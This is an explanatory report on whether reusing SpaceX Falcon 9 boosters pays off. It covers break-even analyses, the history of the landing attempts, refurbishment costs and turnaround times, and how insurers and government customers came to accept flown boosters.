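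The formula also leaves out development costs, which dominated Webb's model. With a $50 million rocket and ten flights per booster, SpaceX would save about $24 million per launch and recover $1 billion in development costs after about 42 launches, ignoring interest. With three flights per booster, it would need about 59 launches.

### Why ULA found ten flights and Musk two or three

ULA's figure dates from 2015. George Sowers of ULA had proposed a "reuse index", the cost per kilogram of a reusable rocket divided by that of an expendable one. *Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse* (Ragab, Cheatwood and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare SpaceX's method with ULA's plan to recover only the engines of its Vulcan rocket. The engines would separate from the tanks, fall behind an inflatable heat shield and descend under a steerable parachute until a helicopter caught them. By this index, recovering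 the engines would pay off after a couple of uses. Landing a whole booster on a barge would take ten uses to pay off, and returning it to the launch site would never do so.

ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, stood by this analysis in 2020. He told Aviation Week that nobody had yet shown that flying boosters back made economic sense on a recurring basis, and added, "We've seen nothing yet that changes our analysis on that."

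Musk answered ULA in a Twitter reply to Michael Baylor of NASASpaceflight, which *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?* dates to 19 August 2020. Baylor had written that ULA put break-even at ten flights and that SpaceX had reached six with one booster. Musk put the payload reduction at less than 40 per cent and recovery and refurbishment at less than 10 per cent, "so you're roughly even with 2 flights, definitely ahead with 3".

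Musk's two percentages are upper limits, and at those limits reuse takes more than two flights to break even. With k = 0.6, b = 0.6 and r = 0.06, break-even comes at 4.3 flights. Musk was also counting the fairing, which raises b, the reused share of the cost, to 0.7. If r rises in proportion, to 0.07, break-even comes at three flights. His figure of two flights is right only if the payload loss is well below 40 per cent, as it is for drone-ship landings on flights to low orbit.

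ULA's formula also included a term missing from Musk's reply: F, the factor by which the cost of building each booster rises when the factory builds fewer of them. With it, b/n becomes Fb/n. The next table starts from the Falcon 9 values above and changes them one at a time towards ULA's assumptions, keeping the earlier changes. The payload loss is ULA's. The booster share comes from Reed and colleagues, who attributed roughly half the cost of a launch to the booster and about a third to operations. The last two values are illustrative.

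| Assumption changed | Break-even flight count |
|---|---|
| none (b = 0.6, r = 0.06, k = 0.77, F = 1) | 2.0 |
| payload loss of 30% (k = 0.70) | 2.5 |
| booster half the cost (b = 0.5) | 3.6 |
| costlier recovery and refurbishment (r = 0.10) | 5 |
| low production doubles the cost of a booster (F = 2) | 10 |

Ragab and colleagues attributed the ten-flight break-even mainly to the 30 per cent payload loss. But that loss alone adds only half a flight to the Falcon 9 figure. It matters much more when the other assumptions are already unfavourable. With all of ULA's other values, raising the loss from 23 to 30 per cent moves break-even from six flights to ten. The saving and the penalty are then nearly equal, so a small error in either changes the answer a great deal.

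The companies' assumptions in the table differ most on booster production. F rises if a company launches as often as before but builds fewer boosters. It stays near 1 if the company keeps building boosters at the same rate and launches more often. Each company could have been right about its own business, since ULA had a steady schedule of government launches and SpaceX was about to launch thousands of its own satellites.

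Bruno also pointed out that a cheaper rocket makes reuse harder to justify, because the recovered part is worth less. In the formula, break-even rises from two flights to nearly four if the booster's share of the cost falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and nothing else changes.

By the spring of 2020, SpaceX had flown 14 Block 5 boosters on 31 missions, according to Aviation Week, an average of about 2.2 flights each. That put the fleet at or just past break-even by Musk's measure but far short of it by ULA's, so the flight record could not settle whether reuse paid.

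### What SpaceX forecast

SpaceX's public forecasts went far beyond breaking even. In 2011 Musk said that if a rocket could fly a thousand times, its construction would cost only about $50,000 a flight, which would allow "about a hundred-fold reduction in launch costs". A hundredfold reduction from $50 million would bring the cost of a launch to $500,000, leaving about $250,000 after construction and propellant for every inspection, repair, ship and launch crew. In 2020 Musk put the cost of refurbishing a booster alone at $1 million. He had been more cautious in 2011 about whether the landings would work, saying "we could fail" and warning that the simulations could be wrong.

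When he forecast the hundredfold reduction in February 2012, he also told Simberg (2012) that it was theoretical and required "a very high flight rate, just like aircraft". At a low rate, he expected costs to fall by about 50 per cent. The formula gives nearly the same result, a cost per launch of 0.52, for a booster that flies ten times. In March 2017 he was still "highly confident" of a hundredfold reduction, but suggested that it might take a larger, fully reusable successor to Falcon 9.

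SpaceX's forecasts of the savings from reuse shrank between 2014 and 2016. In January 2014 the company said that a launch on a reusable Falcon 9 might cost $5 million to $7 million. Musk later said that the upper stage accounts for about $10 million of the cost of a $50 million rocket, so that price was possible only if SpaceX recovered the upper stage as well. In March 2016 Shotwell estimated that a launch with a used booster would cost about $40 million, 30 per cent below the price at the time, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX estimates 30% price cut from reusable 1st stage*.

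SpaceX's dates for the first re-flight also slipped. In September 2013 the company said it could come as early as late 2014. In March 2014 Shotwell hoped for 2015 and called the work "a really hard problem". In October 2014, according to Foust's *Reusability revival*, Musk said it was "probably 80 to 90 percent likely" that one of the coming flights would land and fly again. After the first landing, in December 2015, SpaceX expected a re-flight in 2016, but it didn't happen until March 2017.

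On the evening of that flight, Musk set a new target of re-flying a booster within 24 hours with no changes to the hardware. He thought SpaceX might do it by the end of 2017 and was confident it would in 2018. Shotwell repeated the 24-hour promise a week later. The Space Review was doubtful at the time, because crews would also have to move the booster from its landing site and join it to a new upper stage and payload.

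SpaceX designed Block 5 boosters for ten flights with little maintenance and up to 100 with refurbishment. In March 2020 Shotwell did not expect to need more than ten flights from any of them, a forecast that proved too cautious. Five months later Musk saw no obvious limit to the number of flights and thought that 100 or more were possible.

### The upper stage that SpaceX never recovered

The 2011 plan covered both stages. In SpaceX's animation, the upper stage released its payload, fired its engine to leave orbit and re-entered nose first behind a heat shield. It then turned around and landed under engine power, as the booster did.

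By late 2014 SpaceX had shelved its plan to reuse the upper stage. The formula helps to show how little room there was for the extra weight. If the booster and the upper stage both fly ten times, and the upper stage needs no refurbishment, the cost of a launch falls from 0.52 to 0.34 of the cost of an expendable one, about a third less. Recovering the upper stage therefore pays only if it takes less than about a third of the remaining payload. That allows about 6 tonnes of heat shield, legs and landing propellant for low orbit, but only 1.9 tonnes for geostationary transfer orbit, half the empty stage's weight. The stage also comes back faster from transfer orbit, at about 10 km/s instead of 7 or 8. Anything close to the 1.9-tonne limit would also have left Falcon 9 unable to launch the 5.5-tonne satellites that its standard price covered, when such satellites were the main commercial market.

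In March 2016 SpaceX had no intention of recovering the stage, but a year later Musk proposed trying it as a "Hail Mary", since a failed attempt would only destroy a stage that was lost on every flight anyway. The next day he suggested an attempt on the first flight of Falcon Heavy, the three-booster version of the rocket, and gave it low odds. Within about a week he was saying SpaceX could reuse all of the rocket's major components by 2018, as Morris (2017) reported in *Musk*.

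In November 2018 SpaceX considered rebuilding a Falcon 9 upper stage as a small winged test vehicle for re-entry. Musk dropped the plan two weeks later, and the company shifted the work to Starship, a much larger rocket designed from the start to bring back both stages.

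## Could a booster be landed?

SpaceX landed its first booster in December 2015, five and a half years after Falcon 9 first flew. It did most of its landing tests on launches that customers had paid for, where a failed landing cost little because the company would otherwise have dropped the booster in the sea.

### Parachutes, hops and ocean tests

The boosters on the first two flights, in June and December 2010, carried parachutes. Both broke up on re-entry before the parachutes could open. SpaceX gave up on parachutes and turned to landing boosters with their engines. It began to study the idea after Masten Space Systems, a small American company, relit a rocket engine in mid-air and landed the vehicle.

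SpaceX tested the low, slow final part of the descent in Texas. Grasshopper, a test vehicle made from a Falcon 9 booster, flew eight times between September 2012 and October 2013 and landed every time. Its successor, F9R Dev1, landed after its first four flights in 2014, and SpaceX lost it on the fifth. Testing the fall from high altitude required a real launch. In March 2013 the company announced that it would practise over the ocean, that it expected several failures, and that a booster would return to the launch site no earlier than mid-2014.

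The entry burn was largely unexplored. The engines fire into supersonic air, and their exhaust disturbs the flow around the booster, which can make the booster hard to control. No one was known to have lit a rocket engine in those conditions before SpaceX tried it on 29 September 2013, after launching the Canadian satellite CASSIOPE. Three engines relit and the booster survived re-entry. Lower down, the air made it roll faster than its thrusters could correct. The roll flung the remaining propellant against the tank walls, cutting off the supply to the centre engine. The engine shut down, and the booster hit the sea hard.

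Shotwell later said that the company had come "really, really close" to recovering it, The Space Review reported. She had some reason to say so, because the booster had survived the least familiar part of the descent and the roll had a fairly simple fix. SpaceX fitted another booster with stronger nitrogen thrusters and, for the first time, legs. It tried again on 18 April 2014, after launching cargo to the International Space Station. This booster reached the water without spinning and with almost no vertical speed. It kept sending data for eight seconds, until it fell on its side, and rough seas then destroyed it.

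In July 2014 another booster flew back towards the coast and touched down softly, but its hull broke, either on touchdown or when it toppled. In September a fourth ran out of liquid oxygen. NASA filmed that descent in infrared to learn whether engines could slow heavy spacecraft in the thin air of Mars. The ocean tests had shown that a booster could survive re-entry and come to a stop at the surface, but the first four had come down far too inaccurately to hit a drone ship's deck.

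### Missing the ship

SpaceX added grid fins for the first drone-ship attempt, on 10 January 2015. The fins steered the booster to the ship but ran out of hydraulic fluid about a minute before landing, and the booster crashed on the deck.

In February, waves as high as three storeys broke over the ship and one of its four thrusters failed, so SpaceX aimed that month's booster at open water. It came down upright within 10 metres of its target. On 14 April the next one reached the ship, but a sticking valve made its engine slow to respond. It touched the deck while still moving sideways, tipped over and exploded.

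The June launch failed before the booster could attempt a landing. A tank in the upper stage burst, and the rocket broke up two and a half minutes after liftoff. SpaceX did not fly again for almost six months.

SpaceX returned to flight on 21 December with the first Full Thrust rocket, which had about a third more performance than the previous version, according to The Space Review's *A step towards reusability*. SpaceX had delayed the launch by a day because its statistical analysis showed that the booster would then have a somewhat better chance of landing. Musk watched from outside the control centre. The sonic boom reached him as the booster touched down, and he thought it had exploded until he went back inside and saw on video that it had landed.

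The conditions were favourable because the payload was only about two tonnes, which left plenty of propellant for the return, and because a concrete pad, unlike a ship, doesn't move. Two more attempts to land at sea failed before one succeeded. On 17 January 2016 a booster of the older v1.1 type landed gently on a ship, but one leg failed to lock, possibly because of ice, and it fell over and exploded. On 4 March a booster that had launched a 5.3-tonne satellite towards geostationary orbit came back with very little propellant and hit the deck hard. SpaceX had not expected it to survive.

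On 8 April, after another cargo launch to the space station, a booster landed on a ship about 300 km off the Florida coast. The rocket's stages had separated at 6,650 km/h. A month later SpaceX tried again after a launch to geostationary transfer orbit. This time the stages separated at 8,350 km/h, so the booster had nearly 60 per cent more kinetic energy per kilogram. It made no boostback burn to reduce its speed, and re-entry heating was about five times as great. To save propellant, the booster fell for as long as possible before braking sharply on three engines, and it also landed.

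In June 2016 a booster ran out of liquid oxygen just above the deck, the last failed landing of the year. All five failed attempts of 2015 and 2016 went wrong in roughly the final minute. Two were on flights to transfer orbit with little or no propellant to spare. The other three were caused by problems with hydraulic fluid, a valve and a latch, which SpaceX could correct without changing the method. From January 2017, SpaceX stopped describing the landings as experimental.

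### The odds stated beforehand

SpaceX gave odds for several of these attempts.

| Attempt or period | Odds given beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013, ocean | about 10% | engine shut down; hard impact |
| April 2014, ocean | "not quite 50-50" | soft touchdown; booster lost in rough seas |
| January 2015, drone ship | 50% or less | crashed on the deck |
| March 2016, drone ship | success not expected | crashed on the deck |
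| Rest of 2016 | about 70% | 5 of 7 landed (71%) |
| 2017 | 90%, as a hope | 14 of 14 landed |

Shotwell gave the April 2014 odds in a March interview. She called the work almost a science project, and expected SpaceX to keep making a little progress and then taking a step back. Whether the test counts as a success depends on whether she meant a soft touchdown or recovering the booster. The booster touched down softly, as SpaceX intended, but the sea prevented the recovery Shotwell had also hoped for.

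Musk gave the figures for 2016 and 2017 two days after the failure of 17 January 2016, so it is fair to compare his 2016 figure only with the seven later attempts that year. The perfect record in 2017 does not show that he was too cautious. If each landing had had a 90 per cent chance of success, 14 successes in a row would still have happened in about one such year out of every four or five.

These forecasts are few, and all came from SpaceX itself, but they held up well. The company was less accurate about dates. In March 2014 Shotwell hoped to bring a booster back to the launch site by the end of that year, but SpaceX did not do so until the end of 2015.

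### Who said it could not be done

It is hard to find a named expert who said a booster could not land. Bowles of Arianespace came nearest, but he dismissed reuse and low launch prices, not the landing. Slack and Israël did not treat reuse as a priority, Dumbacher worried about refurbishment, and Sowers and his colleagues at ULA assumed in their break-even analysis that a booster could land.

Two more doubters spoke in April 2015, on the day of the second crash on a drone ship. John Logsdon, a space policy expert at George Washington University, said in Scientific American's *SpaceX Faces the Hard Truth about Soft Landings* that SpaceX had to fly the same booster frequently without expensive servicing. "A successful landing is just an initial step," he said. Leroy Chiao, a former NASA astronaut turned industry consultant, added that recertifying a used rocket as fit to fly could be very expensive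 if SpaceX set up the process badly.

None of these seven people said that landing was impossible. The public statement closest to predicting failure was SpaceX's own estimate, in September 2013, of a 10 per cent chance of success for a single test.

### The reaction to the first landing

In November 2015, a month before SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster, Blue Origin's New Shepard returned from space and landed upright. New Shepard goes almost straight up and comes straight down without putting anything in orbit. Bezos congratulated SpaceX on landing its "suborbital booster stage" and added, "Welcome to the club!" His description was accurate, since a Falcon 9 booster doesn't reach orbit either. But *SpaceX landing hailed as giant leap for space travel* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) cites analysts who said SpaceX had solved a much harder problem, with a far bigger rocket that flew higher and faster.

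Some observers were delighted. Charles Lurio, a space analyst in Boston, told the same newspaper that he hadn't been so excited since the Moon landing. Defense News (2016) reported that Marco Caceres, director of space studies at the consultancy Teal Group, thought reusable rockets could revolutionize the launch market, but only if they became the norm.

The journalist William Harwood asked several experts for their views the day after the landing. Spaceflight Now ran his article as *SpaceX rocket landing applauded, but experts say implications TBD* (2015), and CBS News ran a version as *Experts applaud SpaceX rocket landing, potential savings*. All four experts quoted praised the achievement. Joan Johnson-Freese of the Naval War College called it "a very big deal" and thought only a private company could have taken the risk. Mike Griffin, a former head of NASA, valued the chance to examine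 a booster after flight and thought firing engines in supersonic flight would help with landing heavy payloads on Mars.

The other two turned to refurbishment. Wayne Hale, a former Space Shuttle programme manager, said the Shuttle had failed there. He considered the Falcon 9 booster simpler than the Shuttle, but rocket engines run with little margin for error, and the savings would depend on how much work they needed between flights. Reuse could save a lot of money, he said, or "wind up like the shuttle and not save anything." Logsdon wanted to know how close to launch-ready the booster was when it came back. He also thought the business case depended on launching frequently.

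Jean-Yves Le Gall, the president of the French space agency CNES, said in AFP's *SpaceX landing a 'feat' but not yet a game-changer, expert says* (2015) that SpaceX had recovered a rocket but had not reused one. He described a wide gap between a perfect world, in which a launcher flies repeatedly without repairs, and the real world, in which it needs repairs and "only works once or twice".

Logsdon had set the same test in April, before SpaceX had landed anything, so he, at least, did not invent it in response to the landing. Dumbacher had raised the cost of refurbishment a year before Logsdon. Few experts had treated landing a booster as the decisive question, and once SpaceX had done it, attention turned to the question they had been asking all along.

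Musk called the landing "a revolutionary moment", but said it would take a few years to work out how to refurbish and reuse boosters effectively. He planned to keep the landed booster on the ground for tests.

A weakness of the test was that nobody had put numbers to it. Logsdon did not say how many flights would count as frequent reuse or how much servicing would be too expensive, so sceptics could later raise the standard without contradicting their own 2015 statements.

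### The landing record

The table shows the landing record since the first attempt on a solid surface. It includes Falcon Heavy, which can add up to three attempts per flight.

| Year | Attempts | Landings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2016 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 2017 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 2018 | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| 2019 | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| 2020 | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| 2021 | 31 | 30 | 97% |
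| 2022 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 2023 | 99 | 99 | 100% |
| 2024 | 132 | 131 | 99% |
| 2025 to 30 November 2026 | 291 | 290 | 99.7% |
| Total | 693 | 680 | 98.1% |

The most recent count is slightly higher, at 682 landings in 695 attempts, with 13 failures. Falcon 9 launches alone had 659 landings in 670 attempts, with 11 failures. The other two failures were of Falcon Heavy's centre booster, in February 2018 and June 2019.

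The yearly figures add up to 259 landings by the end of 2023 and 390 by the end of 2024, which fits the milestones others reported at the time. SpaceX made its 300th landing on 23 April 2024, according to Ars Technica's *SpaceX has now landed more boosters than most other rockets ever launch* (2024), and its 400th on 21 January 2025.

The totals exclude flights that SpaceX planned as expendable, so they measure how often attempted landings succeed, not how often boosters return from launches. They also exclude the 2010 parachute attempts, the ocean tests, and the June 2015 launch, in which the rocket broke up on the way to orbit.

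A landing counts as a success even if SpaceX loses the booster afterwards. By August 2026 it had lost three Block 5 boosters during recovery, including the centre booster of a Falcon Heavy in April 2019. If those three counted as failures, the overall rate would drop to 97.7 per cent.

SpaceX landed boosters in six of 11 attempts in 2015 and 2016, 94 of 100 from 2017 to 2021, and 580 of 582 from 2022 to November 2026.

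Webb objected that a long design life is wasted unless the landings are reliable. At the failure rate of 2015 and 2016, a booster would make about two flights on average, whatever its design life. Webb's example of a 5 per cent loss on each flight was close to the actual 6 per cent over the next five years. Since 2022 the loss has been about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a booster designed for 40 flights, the number for which SpaceX now certifies them, would average about 37 if failed landings were the only way to lose it. Because there have been only two failures since 2022, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, but the average would still be about 32.

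## Could a landed booster fly again at modest cost?

By the end of May 2016 SpaceX had landed four boosters and re-flown none. On 30 May Jonathan Hofeller, its vice president for commercial sales, told a conference in Singapore that the company had to find out what refurbishment would cost before it could say how much cheaper a launch on a used booster would be, SpaceNews reported. According to *SpaceX's Reusable Falcon 9*, the investment bank Jefferies had worried in April that a used booster might fail, insurers might charge more, refitting might take too long, and SpaceX might not build up a large enough stock of used boosters. Jefferies still thought that "the direction of travel is clear". At a conference of long-time advocates of reuse that month, The Space Review found doubts that anyone could refurbish and re-fly rockets often enough to repay the cost of developing them.

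A harsher forecast is known only second-hand. Martin Halliwell, chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, said in March 2017 that the chief engineer of another launch company had told him SpaceX would never land a booster, and that if it did, the booster would be "completely wrecked". *SpaceX flies rocket for second time in historic test of cost-cutting technology* (Spaceflight Now, 2017) reports his account, in which he did not name the engineer. Shotwell said a week later that SpaceX had heard "It's completely impossible" for 15 years, but she named nobody either. These anecdotes are weak evidence of what rivals believed, but the claim about wreckage was easy to check once boosters began to come back.

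### The first re-flight

The Luxembourg company SES offered in June 2015 to launch a satellite on a used booster for the right price, according to Advanced Television's *SES ready to “reuse” SpaceX rocket* (2015). SpaceX had not yet landed a booster. On 30 August 2016, the two companies announced a deal to launch SES-10, a communications satellite for Latin America, on the booster that had made the first successful drone-ship landing that April.

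Musk had wanted to re-fly that booster in June 2016 (Davis 2017, *Your hypothetical questions, answered*), and SES then hoped for October. Two days after the announcement, another Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad during fuelling for a test, and SpaceX did not launch again for more than four months. SES-10 flew on 30 March 2017. Everyday Astronaut's *Falcon 9 Full Thrust* gives the time between the booster's two flights as 356 days, but the booster spent much of that time waiting. According to The Drive, SpaceX put the turnaround for reuse at closer to four months.

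SpaceX inspected the whole booster and tested its engines one at a time in Texas before putting them back, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX signs first customer for launch of a reused rocket* (2016). It then fired the reassembled booster on a test stand and again on the launch pad three days before the flight. Musk said the company had been "incredibly paranoid about everything". SpaceX kept the airframe and all nine engines but replaced any auxiliary part that looked even slightly questionable. It also test-fired another recovered booster seven times in the summer of 2016 to learn how much the structure could take.

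Engineers had worried most about the bottom of the booster, which descends first and takes the heat of re-entry and the exhaust of the braking engines. Halliwell had expected significant damage there. He told Spaceflight Now that he found none and that the booster was "in extraordinarily good condition" (*SES stands by SpaceX after getting ‘good discount’ on reused rocket*, 2016). He was one of SpaceX's keenest supporters, but he was also about to fly a satellite on that booster, and SES engineers had watched its refurbishment and tests.

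The booster launched the 5.3-tonne satellite towards geostationary orbit and landed on the same ship as before. SpaceX then retired the booster for display without testing whether it could fly a third time.

In a single answer, Halliwell first called the used booster "less risky", because its engines had already worked in flight, and then said the difference in risk was "absolutely a wash". Neither company disclosed the price. SES had wanted to pay about $30 million, roughly half the list price, while Shotwell had talked of a 30 per cent discount. Halliwell said the actual discount was closer to Shotwell's figure, which implies it was less than 40 per cent. He thought a modest discount made sense because SpaceX had "to do an awful lot of refurbishment". Shotwell proposed a discount of only 10 per cent for later customers.

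Using a flown booster also let SES launch SES-10 at least three months sooner than waiting for a new one, Halliwell told Aerospace America for *What it will take for reusable rockets to revolutionize access to space*. The satellite went on to earn an estimated $2.2 million a month, so three months were worth about $6.6 million to SES, slightly more than a 10 per cent discount on a $62 million launch. SpaceX had a backlog of more than 70 missions at the time, so some early customers may have chosen used boosters as much to avoid the wait as because they trusted the hardware.

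Six days after the launch, Shotwell said the refurbishment had cost "substantially less than half" as much as a new booster. She added that SpaceX had done "way more on this one than we're doing on future ones" (Foust, 2017, *SpaceX Gaining Substantial Cost Savings From Reused Falcon 9*).

Her statement sets only an upper limit on the cost of refurbishment. If a rocket costs $50 million and the booster accounts for 60 per cent of that, half the cost of a booster is $15 million. A launch with a booster refurbished at that price would cost about $35 million, 30 per cent less than one with a new booster, before any recovery costs. So even the first, unusually cautious refurbishment probably saved money on the launch itself, though it did not show that reuse saved money overall. If refurbishment costs half as much as a new booster, reuse needs about nine flights to break even per kilogram, and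 SpaceX still had to recover its development spending. Musk said on the night of the launch that he expected the economics "to start to become sensible next year", The Space Review reported.

### What refurbishment consists of

According to The Space Review, Koenigsmann said in his October 2018 talk that most of the work between flights was on the engines, the heat protection and the aerodynamic covers (panels that shield exposed equipment from the airflow). Crews also inspected the rest of the booster and ran a static fire, a short engine test with the rocket clamped down. SpaceX planned to reduce this work to routine inspections and periodic maintenance, but Koenigsmann said it first needed data from more flights.

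The Space Shuttle showed why such a plan could fail. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engines to fly ten times between inspections, but ground tests showed that technicians would have to check some pump parts after every flight. For the programme's first 20 years, they took the engines out and sent the pumps back to the factory in California, according to Aerospace America. The pump checks are better evidence of wear than the engine removals that the National Academies attributed to convenience. Hale, the former Shuttle manager, said that by the end of the programme the engines could fly "a couple of times" between inspections, but never ten.

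Hale also pointed out a difficulty specific to Falcon 9. Its booster is made of aluminium alloy, and the heat of re-entry can change the metal's properties without leaving obvious damage. SpaceX therefore needed a way to check that a booster that looked sound would not fail structurally on its next flight. If that took slow, detailed tests, inspection could be expensive even when nothing needed repair.

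Michael Leinbach, a former Shuttle launch director, warned that people who reuse a vehicle tend to accept small problems because they did no harm last time, until one becomes serious. A company that keeps reducing its inspections has to guard against this.

Some parts of the early boosters needed redesigning. The aluminium grid fins, for example, could catch fire during descent, until SpaceX switched to titanium. Klotz (2020) reports in *Economics Of Rocket Reuse Still Up In The Air* that Block 5, besides its stronger legs and engines, brought dozens of changes to simplify recovery and reuse. Block 5 first flew in May 2018, and within two months SpaceX was flying no other version. That October, Koenigsmann said the company was still working to "perfect" some of the hotter re-entries. At that point, no booster had flown more than twice.

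### From a year to nine days

The time between flights fell quickly after SES-10. In January 2018 SpaceX launched the GovSat-1 satellite on a booster that had last flown the previous May (Meyer 2018, *A SpaceX Pre-Flown Rocket Just Launched a Secure Communications Satellite Into Orbit*). A Block 5 booster flew in July 2018 and again on 7 October. The booster that launched SpaceX's first astronauts in 2020 flew again two months later (Ewell 2020, *NewSpace*). These intervals include any time a finished booster spent waiting for a payload, so the refurbishment itself may have been faster.

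The turnaround record fell to 14 days in November 2024 and to nine in March 2025, Space Explored reported. BGR's *How Quickly Can SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket Be Ready To Relaunch?* still gives nine days as the fastest. Most turnarounds take longer. Booster B1067 made its 34th flight in March 2026, 32 days after its 33rd, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX launches first stage for record 34th time, passing shuttle Atlantis*. It had averaged about 53 days between launches since its first flight in June 2021.

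The nine-day record is still far from the 24 hours that Musk was confident of reaching in 2018. In July 2017 he also said that "not even the paint" would change between flights. Shotwell had said that reuse did not "really, really" count unless SpaceX could turn a booster around almost as fast as an aircraft. Falcon 9 has not met that standard. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, still defines a re-flight as the use of a booster that the company has recovered, refurbished and certified.

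The missed target matters less for cost than Shotwell's remark suggests. SpaceX launched Falcon rockets 165 times in 2025, according to the investment newsletter longyield. The table shows how many boosters SpaceX would need in service to launch that often at different turnaround times. The figures are rounded up and ignore losses and the extra boosters on Falcon Heavy.

| Time between a booster's flights | Boosters needed |
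|---|---|
| 356 days (SES-10) | 161 |
| 53 days (B1067's average) | 24 |
| 32 days | 15 |
| 9 days (the record) | 5 |
| 1 day (the target) | 1 |

Most of the benefit of faster turnaround came from cutting it from a year to a month or two. With a one-day turnaround, SpaceX could fly the same missions with a smaller fleet, but each booster would wear out sooner, so the company would not necessarily build fewer of them.

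Turnaround time is also indirect evidence about cost. The Shuttle took months to prepare between flights and required thousands of engineers and technicians. A nine-day turnaround leaves no time for that kind of overhaul, but it could still involve expensive replacement parts.

### What refurbishment costs

The table lists several figures for the cost of refurbishing a booster. Its last column compares them with the cost of a new booster, which Musk put at $30 million in his 2018 breakdown of a $50 million rocket.

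| Date | Who gave the figure | Cost of refurbishment | Share of a new booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Shotwell, before any re-flight | $3 million | 10% |
| April 2017 | Shotwell, on SES-10 | "substantially less than half" | under 50% |
| 2020 | Musk | $1 million | 3% |
| August 2020 | Musk | under 10%, including recovery | under 10% |
| 2026 | longyield | about $250,000 | 1% |

None of these figures is audited. Four come from remarks by SpaceX executives, who had an interest in making reuse look cheap, and the newsletter gives no source for the fifth. When asked about savings in March 2020, Shotwell would say only "We save a lot of money", according to Klotz.

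The differences among the lower refurbishment figures have little effect on the cost of a launch. If a booster flies ten times, a launch costs 52 per cent as much as an expendable one when refurbishment costs $3 million, 48 per cent at $1 million and 46 or 47 per cent at $250,000. At $15 million, the ceiling implied by Shotwell's remark about SES-10, it costs 76 per cent. The saving depends much more on whether refurbishment costs a few million dollars or more than ten million, and the figures published since 2017 all point to the lower range.

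SpaceX's prospectus provides firmer numbers, including audited accounts, but the accounts cover the whole company and are hard to apply to a single booster. The launch business took in about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). That does not show that Falcon 9 lost money, because the prospectus groups Falcon with the Dragon capsule and with Starship, which was still in development and had yet to deliver a payload to orbit. The prospectus also includes management's description of the cost of a space flight as "in the tens of millions" of dollars. That range is too broad to show whether reuse lowers the cost, since an expendable Falcon 9 would also cost tens of millions.

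SpaceX's own choices are more persuasive. Of the 165 launches in 2025, 123 carried its own Starlink satellites, by longyield's count. Those flights have no outside customer to impress or offer a discount, and SpaceX bears the loss if the rocket fails. If a refurbished booster cost as much as a new one, the company would have little reason to keep flying B1067, which has mostly launched Starlink satellites. This is good evidence that refurbishing a booster costs less than building one, but it doesn't show how much less, because reuse also saves SpaceX the expense of a larger factory.

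### Satellite operators and their insurers

Operators began to accept used boosters within months of SES-10. The owner of BulgariaSat-1 flew on one in June 2017, also in return for an earlier launch. SES had planned to launch its next satellite, SES-11, on a new booster, but switched to a used one in August 2017 and launched that October. Iridium was partway through seven launches to replace its fleet of communications satellites when it moved the next two to used boosters the same month, according to *Iridium to rely on used SpaceX boosters for next two launches* (2017).

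Most operators insure the launch and the satellite's first year in orbit under one policy, and in 2016 the premium for a Falcon 9 launch was less than 6 per cent of the insured sum. If insurers had charged three percentage points more for a used booster, a satellite and launch insured for $200 million would have cost an extra $6 million to insure, cancelling nearly all of a 10 per cent discount on the launch. It was therefore reasonable in 2016 to fear that insurers could make reuse pointless.

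Insurers did not raise their rates for used boosters. SES reported "no material change" in its premium in August 2016, before any used booster had flown. Iridium's insurers confirmed in October 2017 that its premium would not go up.

These early decisions are weaker evidence than they look, because insurers were competing hard for business. Falcon 9's insurance rate had fallen by nearly half in two years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Rocket science?* (2016). One insurer admitted to SpaceNews that underwriters were not always sure what changes SpaceX had made to the rockets they insured. The insurers of SES-11 did not charge extra for its used booster either, but they had agreed the rate months earlier, and by then it was higher than the going rate for an all-new rocket, according to Seradata's *SES-11 to fly on reused first stage Falcon 9* (2017).

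Insurance rates rose after a European Vega rocket failed in 2019 and destroyed the Falcon Eye 1 satellite, which cost insurers more than $400 million. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told SpaceNews that the steepest increases were for Ariane 5 and Falcon 9, whose rates had been lowest. Insurers now had reason to look for extra risk and could charge more for it. Yet in the autumn of 2020 Jeff Poliseno, who ran Aon's space business, told Ewell that the market did not rate a used Falcon "any higher than a new one". Some insurers still hesitated when a booster was about to make more flights than any had before, which Poliseno said brought "some more questions".

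Halliwell predicted in March 2017 that within 24 months it would be "irrelevant" to customers whether a booster was new. He was about right for commercial operators, but government customers took longer.

### NASA and the US military

By the summer of 2017, NASA was considering used boosters for cargo flights to the International Space Station, and it accepted one that December. That booster had flown only once, on an earlier NASA cargo mission, so the agency knew its history. NASA was similarly cautious when astronauts first rode on a used booster, in April 2021. That booster had also flown only once, on NASA's preceding crew launch. NASA later relaxed this practice. B1067 first flew in June 2021, carrying NASA cargo, and over the next year it launched two crews and several commercial satellites, according to Ars Technica's *A Falcon 9 booster turns 5 years old* (2026).

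The military was slower to adopt used boosters, despite early enthusiasm from General John Raymond, head of Air Force Space Command. A week after SES-10, he said he would be comfortable flying on one, according to Reuters' *Air Force Space Chief Open to Using Recycled SpaceX Rockets* (2017). But the Air Force would first have to certify that a used booster could deliver its satellites safely, and all three of the launches it had bought from SpaceX were to use new ones. Claire Leon, who oversaw the purchase of launches for the Air Force, did not expect reuse in the near term, because it would need a second certification process and the service had barely finished the first. A draft request for launches from 2022 onwards still used the term "evolved expendable launch vehicles".

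For a time, commercial customers flew on used boosters whose first flights the government had bought. The booster that launched GovSat-1, a joint venture between SES and the government of Luxembourg, had carried an American spy satellite on its first flight. In March 2020 Shotwell said that some government customers still wanted new boosters but that she expected them to accept used ones eventually. In June 2021 the military launched a GPS navigation satellite on a booster that had flown once before, carrying the previous GPS satellite.

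By March 2025 the US government no longer insisted on such a short flight history. The booster that set the nine-day record had flown three times in four months, carrying 131 small satellites for various customers on its second flight and two NASA science missions on its third. On its fourth flight it launched a mission for the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

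## How many flights can one booster make, and are old boosters less reliable?

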